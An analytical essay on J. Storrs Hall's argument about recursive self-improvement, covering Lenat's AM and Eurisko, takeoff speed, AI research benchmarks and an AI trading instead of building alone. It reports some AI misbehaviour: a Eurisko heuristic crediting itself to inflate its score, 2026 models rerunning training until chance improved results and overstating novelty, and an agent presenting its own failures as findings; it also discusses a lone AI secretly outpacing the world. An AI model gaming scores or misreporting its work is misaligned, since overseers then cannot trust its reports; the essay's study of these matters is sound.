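# J. Storrs Hall's "Self-improving AI: an Analysis" and the limits of an AI improving alone

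## What Hall asked in 2007, and why early learning programs stalled

In 2007, J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist known mostly for his work on molecular nanotechnology, published a short paper on whether a machine could keep improving itself without limit. He was considering recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the abilities it uses to improve itself, so each gain can help produce the next. The idea is about as old as the field. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the meeting that gave AI its name, listed self-improvement among seven aspects of the AI problem to study.

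The statistician I. J. Good drew the best-known conclusion from it in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, takes this as the basic argument for expecting AI to far exceed human intelligence.

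Later writers call the rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI a takeoff, and they disagree mostly about its speed. A hard takeoff lasts minutes to months and usually happens inside one project, while a soft takeoff lasts years or decades and involves many projects and the wider economy. Hard takeoff stories tend to involve solo self-improvement, in which one AI or project makes its own inputs instead of buying them or learning them from others.

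In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) starts with a question that precedes the dispute about speed, which is whether any level of learning ability would let a system improve itself without limit. He calls that level "universality" by analogy with the theory of computation, where a universal machine can run any program, but the two notions are distinct. He concluded that universality is possible but would take a community of research-level minds, so any takeoff would be slower than many feared. His argument that a young AI would gain more by specialising and trading is not in the 2007 paper but in separate work, apparently a 2008 workshop paper.

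Universality differs from both human-level intelligence and speed, though it is easily confused with them. If people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine can build another at the same level, and so on forever, without any of them being cleverer than the first. As for speed, Hall estimated from Moore's law that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same cost would run a thousand times faster than a person, and could read a book in a second or take a college course in ten minutes. He admitted that it is hard not to call such a machine more powerful than a human. Still, a faster machine of the same kind has the same ceiling, if there is one, and only reaches it sooner.

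### The child machine and the bootstrap fallacy

In 1950, Alan Turing estimated that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and that at this rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write an intelligent program by hand. He preferred the shortcut of programming an imitation of a child's mind and then educating it. He assumed this education would take about as much effort as a human child's, which Hall puts at less than 1% of the effort of writing the adult program by hand. Hall adds that an adult mind can still learn, draw inferences and form concepts, so anyone who programs one directly has to program those abilities too. They might as well program those abilities first and let the machine learn the rest.

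Turing hoped that a child's brain held "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Hall thought this was optimistic. By his account, AI research mostly tried to build a mind directly for the next half-century, and came close to one that had everything except the ability to learn and grow.

Some researchers tried to build learning programs that improved themselves, but the programs stalled at a disappointingly low level. That experience led to a dictum with a fairly strong following in AI and cognitive science, which holds that the idea of an endlessly self-improving machine is a mistake, the "bootstrap fallacy". *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) still lists the phrase among its keywords. Hall accepts that the dictum is true of many particular machines, but doubts that one can generalize from them to all possible machines. Two programs by Douglas Lenat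 of Stanford University provide a test of that generalization.

### AM

AM, a 1976 program, looked for new ideas in elementary mathematics. Lenat gave it 243 heuristics and about a hundred simple concepts from finite set theory. Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982) describes heuristics as informal rules of judgement that guide a program toward plausible paths and away from implausible ones.

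AM defined each concept with a few lines of code in the programming language Lisp, which tested whether something was an example of the concept. The code for "set of sets" checked that the thing was a set and that all its members were sets. AM made new concepts by altering and combining these pieces of code. For example, replacing "set" with "list" produces a test for lists of lists, a concept nobody had typed in. AM then generated examples of the new concept, looked for regularities among them, and used further heuristics to rate how useful and interesting the concept was. It added highly rated concepts to its vocabulary and used them to make more.

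AM got surprisingly far. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) traces its path from sets to number theory. AM had a test for whether two lists were equal, and loosened it into a test for whether they had the same length. A heuristic named CANONIZE then looked for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same length would become equal. It found one by replacing every element with the same token, T, so that a list of any five things became a list of five Ts. Lenat recognised that these lists represented numbers and named them "Numbers". Operations on lists, restricted to the lists of Ts, became addition and multiplication. Later AM found that some factorisations, but not most, were pairs. It made a separate concept of the pairs and collected the numbers they came from, which were the primes. It then restricted addition to primes, found that the sums looked like the even numbers, and proposed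 Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

Mathematicians already knew all of this, and AM's progress then stalled. Lenat explains why in *EURISKO* (1983), and his explanation also makes the earlier successes less impressive. AM had really been exploring the space of short Lisp programs, not mathematics. Lisp is so closely tied to mathematics that a small random change to the code for one useful concept often produced the code for another. Lenat writes that, seen this way, it looks "much more like a fluke that AM worked". As AM built new concepts out of old ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. A random change to code that long rarely produces anything useful, so the "hit rate", the share of new concepts worth having, fell.

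### Eurisko

Lenat's first remedy was to have the program discover new heuristics for the new fields it was opening up. Eurisko, which he conceived in 1976, treats each heuristic as another concept, so heuristics can operate on heuristics, including themselves. This is a fairly literal form of recursive self-improvement. Each heuristic consisted of an IF part and a THEN part, some of them more than a page of Lisp, and at first random changes to them nearly always produced rules that were useless or worse. Over six years Lenat split these parts into dozens of small labelled "slots", each holding one kind of condition or action. The average piece of code shrank from sixty lines to three, and the old operations began to produce good heuristics again.

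Eurisko's most famous results came from a wargame, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players spend a trillion credits on a space fleet under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts describing the game. Eurisko then designed fleets, fought them against each other in simulation, identified how the winner differed from the loser, and proposed several general rules that would each have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles and built new fleets to decide between those that remained. Nearly all the human entrants fielded about twenty huge ships. Eurisko's fleet of 96 small, slow, heavily armoured ships won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

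Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had won by finding loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and crewed them with 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat also helped during the 1,300 hours Eurisko ran. About every twelve hours he went through the output, threw out heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and added that neither could have won alone.

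Eurisko's record elsewhere is mixed. It invented a compact component for three-dimensional microchips that computes two logical functions at once. In mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts over 500 hours, of which 200 proved interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics. But it found no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat wondered whether too many great minds had already explored those fields.

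Eurisko's attempts to improve itself bear directly on Hall's question. Lenat had stored the program's own control loop as concepts so that Eurisko could rewrite it, but the rewriting "always resulted in bugs". Changes to its ordinary code occasionally made it faster, but mostly did nothing or broke something. When one new heuristic rose almost to the maximum score of 999, Lenat's team investigated and found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture. Lenat found this hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to any safeguard he might write. He eventually put a small core of code beyond their reach, which kept the part of Eurisko that judged improvements separate from the part being improved.

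### Why they stopped

Lenat and Brown (1983), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, emphasize representation, the form in which a program stores what it knows. AM reached its limit because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat and Brown report that getting a program to learn heuristics was much harder than expected, because form and content had happened to match in AM but did not match for heuristics. On this view, a self-improving program has to keep reinventing its own language. Eurisko did some of this, adding about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics.

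Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs at MIT, found a different fault. Discovery can continue only if a program can reuse the concepts it produces as raw material for the same process. CANONIZE, the heuristic behind AM's greatest leap, broke this cycle. It recognised only a handful of simple relations between lists, and the "Numbers" it produced had no structure it could work on again, so it could fire only once.

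In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum blame how little knowledge AM and Eurisko started with, since learning speeds up with what one already knows. They compare the programs to a campfire that dies out because it is too small and too far from the trees to start a blaze. Lenat had earlier hoped that the bottleneck would be the need for new representations, but he no longer thought so.

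Nobody established which of these is right. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure for AI, because no one ran the follow-up studies that would have shown why it worked and why it stopped.

### Three arguments against universality

Hall's first argument against universality comes from animals. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees learn, but each species has a clear limit on the concepts it can form, and chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI however long they try. Humans look similar on a larger scale. They learn fast in childhood, in fixed phases, and then settle into a mature and fairly static understanding of the world. Nobody has seen a person undergo runaway self-improvement. Since no known intelligence has the proposed universality, its proponents need to explain how it would work.

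The demand for an explanation is fair, but the argument is weak evidence about all possible minds. It is based on brains that evolved to keep animals alive, and no animal needed unlimited learning for that. It is also about individuals, whereas Hall's own best example of unlimited improvement is a group, the scientific community.

The argument from experience is the bootstrap fallacy proper. In 1958 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which never showed the general learning it was designed for. Hall sorts the long series of general architectures that followed into programs that learned from experience but only within a predefined area, and general programs that "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Automatic programming, the obvious route to a machine that extends itself, was a strong subfield until about 1980 but had largely disappeared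 by the time he wrote. Its main survivor, genetic programming, reached the same limit as AM and Eurisko.

Fifty years of failure is evidence against self-improving AI, but how much it shows depends on why the programs failed. In AM and Eurisko, the best-documented cases, the causes were a poor match between code and concepts, a heuristic that could not use its own output, and a small stock of initial knowledge. These are faults of particular designs and don't show that every design must stall. A sceptic can answer that each repair exposed another fault: AM lacked heuristics, Eurisko supplied them but lacked slots, and once it had slots it lacked common knowledge of the world. We would see this pattern if there were always another obstacle, but also if the programs were far below some threshold, which is Hall's reading. He says that the case for calling self-improvement a fallacy generalises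 from brains and systems below the level of universality. He may be right, but this reply would excuse any number of failures, so it can't count as evidence for universality, and someone still has to show that the threshold exists.

Only the argument from inductive bias applies to all possible learners. An inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lets a learner generalise from limited data. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of observations, and without a bias the learner has no basis for choosing among them. A stronger bias makes learning faster, but it also narrows what the system learns easily and makes it more likely to get stuck on a solution that is only better than similar solutions. So any learner fast enough to be usable is limited in generality, and a universal learner is impossible.

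AM fits this description well. Its bias was Lisp, which put elementary mathematics within easy reach and most other things out of reach. Eurisko illustrates the opposite case. Lenat had included the most general methods known, such as generate-and-test, and their scores sank because they hardly ever produced anything. But it is doubtful that a learner is stuck with the bias it starts with, as the argument assumes. Hall answers that people's general learning ability also has a bias, but one built up through experience and free to go in any direction, and that a community can try many biases where an individual may settle on a wrong one. Eurisko changed its own bias in a small way when it added new slots. One could object that whatever rule a learner uses to revise its bias is itself a bias. This regress shows that no learner is free of assumptions, but not that its most basic assumptions must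 limit how far it can improve, which the impossibility claim requires.

### Arguments for universality

Hall then gives several arguments on the other side, most of which are stronger as rebuttals to the claim that self-improvement is impossible than as evidence that it is possible.

The most exact is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method of prediction named after Ray Solomonoff. It considers every program that could have produced the data seen so far, gives a program *n* bits long the weight 1/2ⁿ, so that shorter programs count for more, and predicts the continuation with the most total weight. Solomonoff proved that the method is complete, meaning that if the data contain any regularity a program could capture, the predictions will come to reflect it. No machine can carry out the method, because that would require knowing what every possible program eventually does. Hall points out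 that the method could not be complete if a machine could carry it out. If a computer could run a complete predictor, someone could write a program that always outputs the opposite of the predictor's next prediction, and the predictor would then fail forever on a perfectly regular sequence.

Hall concludes from this that a computable machine can approximate the ideal ever more closely, so no theorem can prove that learning must stop at a fixed level. That seems right, but even if a better approximation exists, a system may not be able to improve itself into one before running out of time and hardware. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, so a machine that tries them all doubles its work with each added bit.

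The next argument is an analogy with living cells. Engineers had never built a factory that could reproduce itself, so someone who knew only factories might think self-reproduction impossible, but cells do it. The mathematician John von Neumann studied self-replication because he was looking for machines that could get past what he called the "complexity barrier" and produce things more complex than themselves. Hall imagines a mind that builds new software for itself much as a young animal grows into a large one. The analogy shows that something may be possible even if nobody has built it. It is weaker as positive evidence, because a dividing cell makes another cell of about the same complexity, while universality requires complexity to rise over successive versions.

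Evolution is the better comparison because it has kept producing more complex structures. Like AM, it searches and builds structures, and each structure enlarges the space left to search. AM's example suggests that evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Because it didn't, Hall infers that some technique keeps narrowing the search as complexity grows, and that programmers could use the technique if they found it. Lenat found a hint of something similar in a simulation of evolving animals. Random mutation produced almost no progress, but progress was rapid once heuristics guided the mutations, for instance by changing related traits together. He did not know whether real biology works that way. Hall's inference also leaves out scale. Evolution had billions of years and enormous populations, so the length of the search may explain some of what Hall attributes to a technique.

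Hall also appeals to many people's sense that there is no fixed limit to what they could learn with enough time and attention. They think of themselves as something like slow computers with too little memory. He acknowledges the objection that people cannot notice the thoughts they are unable to have, but replies that people cannot picture four-dimensional objects and yet learn to reason about them, more easily with practice. He also concedes that many people reach a limit in mathematics or music, and cites a few polymaths such as Leibniz and von Neumann as counterexamples, though the fact that a few people never reached their limits is poor evidence that they had none.

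Hall's last argument is from human uniqueness. Humans and chimpanzees share almost all their genes, yet there are only about 100,000 chimpanzees in the world, roughly the number of humans born every eight hours. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than those of modern humans, but by the evidence Hall had in 2006, their technology barely changed for 100,000 years, and they disappeared within 6,000 years of modern humans reaching Europe. He thinks a difference this large needs a qualitative explanation, and that a general, unlimited ability to learn would provide it. But a wider ability that still has limits could also explain the difference, as could language, which Neanderthals may or may not have had. And if humans were different because they passed inventions on and added to them, then the unlimited learner, if there is one, is the group. Hall's argument from the scientific community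 starts from this idea.

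## Hall's example of unlimited improvement, the scientific community

Hall found the argument from the scientific community the most compelling of those he considered. It starts with the limits of a single person, who moves information into long-term memory very slowly, probably has a finite total memory, and ages and dies. The scientific community outlives its members and remembers far more than any of them, and Hall saw no upper bound on what it can learn in the long run.

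Science gets stuck for long periods because its ruling paradigms, the assumptions that researchers in a field share, restrict what they can see, much as habits restrict an individual. But over centuries it moves from one paradigm to the next, and Hall regards these shifts as how science normally works. People's evolved intuitions don't seem to set the limit on scientific progress either. People can learn Newtonian physics, even though it requires them to give up an inborn sense of up, down and solid ground.

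The last step of the argument is that anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can also build one that emulates the scientific community. So if the community can improve without limit, universality requires only enough minds of a kind that already exists. Hall adds that science and technology have grown exponentially through positive feedback, and concludes that universality is possible and that we have at least one example of it.

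Hall's example depends mostly on the claim that science has no upper bound, and the evidence for that claim is thin. Nobody has seen modern science reach a limit, but it is only about four centuries old, which is a short record from which to infer that no limit exists. A process can also continue forever while slowing down. The exponential trend is about speed, but the number of scientists grew over the same period, so the trend doesn't show that a given group of researchers got better at making the next discovery.

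Science also improves itself in a narrower sense than Good's ultraintelligent machine would. Researchers have improved their instruments, mathematics and institutions, but their brains have hardly changed. This partly supports Hall, because Eurisko kept breaking when it rewrote its own control loop, and science has made great progress without altering the equivalent part, the brain. But the history of science therefore can't show what happens when a system redesigns its own core.

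### Why one mind might get stuck

Hall doubted that a single machine would do as well as a community, even without the limits of memory and lifespan that may hold individuals back. He thought such a mind might become so set in its ways that it got stuck at a local maximum. A local maximum is better than everything close to it but worse than something further away, so a searcher that accepts only small improvements never leaves it.

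Hall's example of a maverick is Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift against the orthodoxy of geology. Innovation often needs a maverick, and a community can have them because its members learn with different inductive biases. Most people's biases are wrong for a given problem, but someone's may match the structure of some part of reality, and everyone else can copy the result. Hall thought people are only slightly creative and almost always rely on remembered and copied skills. The stock of knowledge grows because people copy the rare inventions.

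This requires members who differ and some way of recognising which of them is right. That recognition can be slow. Most geologists rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift for about half a century, until evidence from the sea floor changed their minds. Hall counts death among the individual's limits, but it may help a community by removing the defenders of old theories. AI developers could get a similar effect by replacing old models with new ones.

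### From a community to a slower takeoff

The writer Vernor Vinge and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that an AI might improve itself too fast for people to guide or control it. Hall was less alarmed, partly for practical reasons. He estimated that only the world's top ten or so supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and that each, if fully dedicated, would produce roughly one normal human intelligence. Even with a complete theory of mind, which nobody had, writing the software would take years, and early versions would be incomplete and full of bugs. People take years to grow up and then about a decade to become expert in a field, including AI programming.

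The example of science gave Hall another reason to expect a slower takeoff. He suspected that the average human mind is just below the level of universality, since our ancestors did not need everyone to innovate. If so, human-level AI would not be enough for self-improvement to feed on itself without limit. That would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

This inference supports a threshold and a delay before anyone crosses it, but not a permanent ceiling, and it provides little evidence about what happens after the threshold. Hall asks whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself in an exponential takeoff. A long wait followed by a fast takeoff fits his premises about as well as a slow rise does.

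For an AI, some of the delays also happen only once. A person's decade of training benefits only that person, but developers can copy a trained program as often as their hardware allows. Hall estimated in 2007 that the world's hardware could run about ten minds. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports the research group Epoch AI's estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist. That is an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models, so far fewer could run at the level of the best models. Still, the number of minds seems unlikely to be the main obstacle now.

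All these copies could also sit in one data centre. To outsiders, this would look like solo self-improvement by one company, though the data centre might hold thousands of researchers checking and building on each other's work. If that counts as a community, Hall's argument makes takeoff by a single mind seem less likely but doesn't rule out takeoff by a single project.

### Hall's figures for speed and IQ

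Hall's thousandfold speed-up in ten years requires hardware to double in speed every year, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. The most often quoted version of Moore's law has a doubling every eighteen months. At that rate, there would be fewer than seven doublings in ten years, a gain of about a hundredfold, and a thousandfold gain would take fifteen years.

Most of his illustrations follow from a factor of a thousand. A college course in ten minutes corresponds to about 170 hours of human study, and a lifetime's intellectual output in two weeks corresponds to 38 years. Reading a book in one second is too fast, because it corresponds to a person reading it in 17 minutes. At a factor of a hundred, the course would take an hour and forty minutes and the lifetime's output about five months. Those speeds are still extraordinary, so the error changes his dates more than his conclusion.

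Current hardware trends don't test the prediction directly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, which is faster than Hall assumed. But part of this growth comes from making more chips, which let developers run more copies of an AI without making any one copy think faster. Bogaart et al. also note that improvements in running AI models can be much larger than a chip's raw speed suggests.

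Hall's IQ figures are also inconsistent. He wrote that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and that this agrees with the roughly 1% of people who become scientists or engineers. On the usual scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, only about 0.4% of people score 140 or more, and the top 1% starts near 135. If 1% of people are scientists or engineers, at least three in five of them must score below 140. Hall could reply that most of these people are not research scientists, and he did warn that IQ tests measure skills that correlate with innovation, not innovation itself.

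Five points of IQ matter little to the argument. A more serious problem is that IQ ranks people against other people, and people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. AI abilities are much more uneven, so "an AI of IQ 140" has no clear meaning and can't be used to locate the threshold.

### Secretaries, truck drivers and programmers

Hall forecast that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He was extrapolating from the decline of automatic programming. A colleague's explanation for that decline, which Hall gives in a footnote, is that a specification much shorter than the program it describes makes sense only to someone who knows a lot about the world, and the programs of the time lacked that knowledge.

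The forecast was wrong about programmers. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's new code (Linford, 2026, *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta*). The engineering newsletter Latent Space, after using more than 20 billion tokens (the units of text a model processes) on practical tasks, described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of a new class of fully capable AI engineers. The colleague's explanation has held up better than the forecast. Language models learn a great deal about the world from text, so they can work from a short request.

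The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure its share of the work, since someone still has to decide what to build and check that it works. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives OpenAI's own figures for a wider range of jobs. Agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs and, without help, complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. OpenAI still calls humans central to AI development.

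So one of Hall's reasons for delay no longer holds, because today's AIs already write much of the software behind their successors. But his threshold was the level of a research scientist. Owen and Bye (2026) tested something close to that in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. They measured the results against a recent human paper, which neither model had seen, on a method by which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

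Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gains on a generous reading, and 15% when adjusted for its slower training. It apparently did this by reusing earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports overstated how novel their methods were. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still could not match it.

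This was one task in one field, and AI may be further along in mathematics. Anthropic says a Claude model has proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and in November 2026 it posted a formal version of the proof written for the proof checker Lean. Mathematicians had not checked the proof when Linford (2026) reported it in *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research*, but if it holds, it is research-level work. One likely reason for such a gap is that a proof checker rejects a bad proof at once, while a lucky training run can be mistaken for a discovery. If so, AIs may cross Hall's threshold field by field, starting where mistakes are easiest to catch.

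### Whether copies of a model make a community

According to Hall, a scientific community succeeds because its members have different biases. Copies of one model start with the same training and therefore the same biases. A million copies that still share those biases might not search much more widely than one.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this likeness. The researchers collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 language models to each of 100 open-ended requests, using settings that encourage variety. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and scored how similar each pair was, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while randomly paired answers from the whole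 collection scored 0.1 to 0.2. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba produced the same motto word for word. Mixing models from different companies may therefore add less variety than expected.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers exaggerate the effect. Randomly paired answers have little in common because they mostly respond to different requests. A fairer comparison uses answers to the same request that express different ideas, and these already have a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8, compared with 61% of the same-request pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured in one of their tests, so the effect is real but smaller.

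Nobody has made the comparison that matters most for Hall's argument, between the models and people. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and human writers might make it nearly as often as the models. The team tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI had written most of them.

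Rewording the request also helped. Asking models to avoid clichés or to choose something other than the obvious answer reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

Metaphors are very different from research, where experiments could give each copy different evidence and make the copies diverge. A closer test is Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in an October round Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the graders applied the standards they use for employees, so only a score of 100% would justify handing over a task. The two leading models averaged 65% and did better at well-defined tasks than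 at ones that needed judgement. GPT-6 Astra, for example, set a limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch tested six newer models in November and none met the employee standard on any task. The six included the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

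Epoch measured quality and did not test whether copies differ from one another. But we would expect a searcher stuck in a local maximum to reuse old ideas and stop at its first attempt, and the models' preference for their own output may be worse for a community of copies. Large numbers can make up for rare originality. If one answer in a thousand contains an unusual idea, a million copies will produce a thousand of them. Someone then has to recognise the good ones, and reviewers who favour work like their own will tend to reject ideas like Wegener's.

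AI agents have begun to copy the institutions of science. Linford reports that they have written 936 studies and started a peer-reviewed journal. This shows that agents can produce papers and organise reviews, but Hall's argument depends on whether the reviewers can tell when an unpopular paper is right. The evidence so far suggests that AI reviewers often can't do this outside fields like mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

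## An AI that trades instead of building everything itself

Researchers buy microscopes, computers and electricity from firms that are better at making them. In 2008, Hall applied the same reasoning to a single young AI and concluded that it would improve faster by selling its work and buying what it needed than by building everything itself.

Hall makes this argument most fully in *Singularity, part 3*, a 2009 Foresight Institute essay. He took it from a paper he had given at AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence, where two of his papers are listed. The abstract of "Variac" in the proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence 2008* (2008), describes a program that learns by modifying itself, so the trade argument very probably comes from the other, a workshop paper called "Engineering Utopia". The essay's wording and figures may differ from that paper's.

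### The circularity objection

Hall argued against stories in which a "seed AI", a program whose purpose is to improve itself, becomes superhuman overnight. He thought many of these stories were circular because they "seem to assume hyperhuman capabilities at the starting point". Thousands of good researchers already work on AI, and together they don't produce a superhuman machine overnight. An AI as capable as one of them shouldn't be expected to do it alone. To succeed, it would have to be far better than all of them from the start, but the story was supposed to explain how it became that capable.

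Hall gave two answers to the objection that an AI, being made of code, may have an unusual talent for improving code. The first was that programmers quickly turn advances in software into tools, which people can use too. The second was that if programming were easy to automate, narrow programs would already have made human programmers drastically more productive, and he saw only steady progress. The second answer no longer holds, since AI now writes most of Anthropic's new code. The first has held up better, because AI companies sell their coding tools to anyone who pays.

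Hall also thought the hardest part of programming is working out what a program should do, which draws on the full range of mental abilities. So he didn't expect an AI to be much better at large programming projects than at everything else.

A reader, JamesG, objected in a comment on the essay that a human-level AI would still have enormous advantages in arithmetic and memory. This is a fair criticism of Hall's decision to count the AI as one human. An AI could be ordinary in most respects and superhuman in a few that matter for research, and an account of self-improvement that starts with such an AI isn't circular. But it still needs a reason why those few abilities are enough, since ordinary computers have had superhuman arithmetic for decades.

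### One AI against 30,000 researchers

Hall estimated how quickly a human-level AI would improve if it worked only on itself. He figured that 1% of Americans were scientists or engineers and that 1% of those worked in fields related to cognitive science, which comes to about 30,000 people. He assumed that together they improved AI at the pace of Moore's law, about 60% a year, so each person contributed 0.002% a year. At that rate, an AI working alone would need about 35,000 years to double its ability.

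Hall thought a self-improving AI would be much better off working as an accountant and spending its salary on new hardware every year than building its own, because it would benefit from the work of everyone who improves hardware. It should switch to building for itself only when its own efforts could match Moore's law, which on Hall's figures means growing to the size of the whole field. An AI that doubled in size every eighteen months would reach that size in about 22 years.

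But the rest of the field would also advance during those years. Hall expected that once an AI cost less than a person with similar abilities, many more minds would go into AI and hardware research, which would speed up progress and lower prices. The AI may get better at making chips, but so will Intel, and in Hall's view "you'll always be better off buying".

He claimed that this conclusion would hold even if his estimates were far off. If a lone human-level AI spent all its resources on itself and the field needed only 300 researchers, 1% of his estimate, it would still improve by only 0.2% a year while the market improved by 60%.

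The researcher Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), counts this among the more convincing arguments against a sudden takeoff. He writes that a lone AI would be competing with the entire world economy, with its 7 billion people, natural resources and physical capital. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who argues that as knowledge grows, a project needs specialists in more and more areas, so a small group can't get far ahead in all of them without hiring specialists, which would make it no longer small.

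### Why buying can beat making

The economic principle behind Hall's advice is comparative advantage. A producer gains by making the things that require it to give up the least other output, and trading for the rest.

An AI has 1,000 hours. It needs one hour to write a unit of software and ten hours to make a chip, and it can buy a chip on the market for two units of software. If it splits its time evenly and makes everything itself, it ends up with 500 units of software and 50 chips. If it writes software for all 1,000 hours and trades half of it for chips, it still has 500 units of software but gets 250 chips.

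Trading works even if the AI is better than everyone else at both writing software and making chips. Suppose human firms need 20 hours to write a unit of software and 40 hours to make a chip. The AI makes chips four times as fast, but in the time it takes to make one, it could write ten units of software, whereas the firms could write only two in the time they take to make a chip.

The AI should make its own chips only if it can produce one in under two hours, the time it takes to write the software that buys one. Suppose it gets chipmaking down to an hour and a half, but meanwhile the chipmakers halve their price from two units of software to one. The AI can now buy a chip with an hour's work, so it should still buy. Getting better at software has the same effect. If the AI learns to write a unit in half an hour while chips still cost two units, it again should build its own only if it can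 make one in under an hour.

The example assumes that the AI is small compared with the market. If it sold so much software that the price of a chip rose to ten units, it would gain nothing by trading. A very large AI might therefore have more reason than Hall's accountant to be self-sufficient, because it would have run out of customers at the old price.

The AI also has to find someone who sells what it needs. Hall thought that an AI with a talent for hardware should design hardware for the market and buy its software improvements. Buying them may be difficult if the AI's design is unusual, since nobody else would have had a reason to develop improvements for it.

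Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* builds this limit into a simple model. An AI project can buy hardware, but it is the best designer of its own software. Its intelligence is *I* = ln(*SH*), the logarithm of the product of its software *S* and hardware *H*. The project can either earn money for hardware or improve its own algorithms. A small addition raises intelligence by about 1/*S* per unit of software or 1/*H* per unit of hardware, so if a unit of each takes the same effort to obtain, the project should add to whichever it has less of. Such an AI would trade a great deal but still do an important part of the work itself.

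### Keeping discoveries secret

Hall's argument relies on improvements reaching the market. An AI that finds a better learning algorithm may prefer to keep it secret, since selling it would also speed up its competitors. If its private discoveries are good enough, it can pull ahead of the rest of the market.

The AI can still trade while doing this. It can buy whatever others sell and pay by selling services, while keeping the methods behind those services secret. Hall's accountant, for instance, could sell tax returns without selling the program that prepares them. Hall's argument gives an AI a strong reason to buy from others, but a much weaker reason to sell them its best work.

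But secrecy keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in the work, and a project that sells little doesn't find out much about what its customers want. Tomasik considers whether governments might take over AI research and hide its results, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. He still expects the hidden research to advance in small steps, because even an ideal algorithm would need a lot of hardware or many approximations to work in the real world.

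### When the AI grows faster than the market

Hall concluded that an AI working alone would fall steadily further behind the market. That is true if the AI grows more slowly, as one human-level AI would on his figures. If it grows faster, it will eventually catch up, however small it starts.

An AI that starts with a thousandth of the capability of the rest of the world catches up once its capability has doubled about ten more times than the world's. How long that takes depends on both growth rates.

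| AI doubles every | World doubles every | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 months | Never |
| 12 months | 24 months | 20 years |
| 1 month | 24 months | About 10 months |
| 12 months | 13 months | 130 years |

If the AI doubles yearly and the world economy doubles every two years, the AI gains one relative doubling every two years and needs twenty years to catch up. If the AI doubles monthly, the world economy will have hardly grown by the time the AI catches up. The world economy's size gives little protection against growth that fast, since making it a thousand times larger would add only about ten months.

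The last row of the table shows how trade could slow the AI's relative rise. If the AI sold its improvements widely, its customers might use them to cut the world's doubling time from 24 months to 13. The AI would still double every year, but it would need 130 years to catch up instead of 20. It would catch up sooner if it kept its discoveries secret.

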